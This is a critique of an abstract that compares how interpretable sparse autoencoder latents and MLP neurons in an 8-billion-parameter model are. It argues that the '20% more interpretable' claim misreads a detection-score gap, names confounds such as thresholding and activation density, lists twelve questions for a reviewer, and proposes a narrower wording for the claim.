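> We train a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 latents on the residual stream of an 8-billion-parameter model. We describe 200 latents and 200 MLP neurons from their top-activating examples and score the descriptions with detection. Latents score 0.78 and neurons 0.65. Latents are 20% more interpretable than neurons.

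The 20% comes from dividing the latents' balanced accuracy of 0.78 by the neurons' 0.65, but guessing already scores 0.5. The latents score 0.28 above chance, which is 87% more than the neurons' 0.15. The latents' descriptions also have a 37% lower error rate. None of these percentages measures an amount of interpretability, so the paper should report the difference of 0.13.

Chance in which units were sampled is unlikely to explain the gap, because its 95% interval is about 0.10 to 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.163 for both groups. The design is the larger problem. Ye and colleagues closed about 85% of their gap by thresholding the neurons, and closing the same share here would leave a gap of 0.02. In the Gemma experiment by Paulo and colleagues, making neurons fire eight times less often raised their scores by only 0.02 or 0.03, and the same increase here would leave a gap of about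 0.10. The abstract gives no information that would help a reader choose between these estimates.

A reviewer should ask:

1. What exactly is the claim, and did the researchers choose this score before they saw the results?
2. Why compare residual-stream latents with MLP neurons, and do the latents still lead if the dictionary comes from the same MLP block?
3. Does the model have gated blocks, and if so, what happened to negative activations?
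4. What are the L0 and the densities on each side, and how large is the gap between units that fire equally often?
5. How many latents did the researchers draw to get 200, and why did they drop the others?
6. Did the scorer also see only strong activations, and did both sides use the same corpus and text length?
7. Which inactive texts did the scorer have to reject, and how do both sides score on hard negatives?
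8. Which models wrote and scored the descriptions, and could a description list more than one meaning?
9. Do the latents also lead in a test without descriptions?
10. What do latents and neurons score with shuffled descriptions and in a randomised network?
11. How far does the gap move with a new draw of texts, another corpus or another scorer?
12. How much of the layer's variance and of the model's loss do the latents and the neurons cover?

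If the researchers can't run anything further, they can still narrow the last sentence of the abstract to what they measured: "On texts chosen from the strongest activations, descriptions of 200 residual-stream latents predicted activity better than descriptions of 200 unthresholded MLP neurons (0.78 against 0.65)." They should keep "unthresholded" only if the answer to question 4 confirms it.
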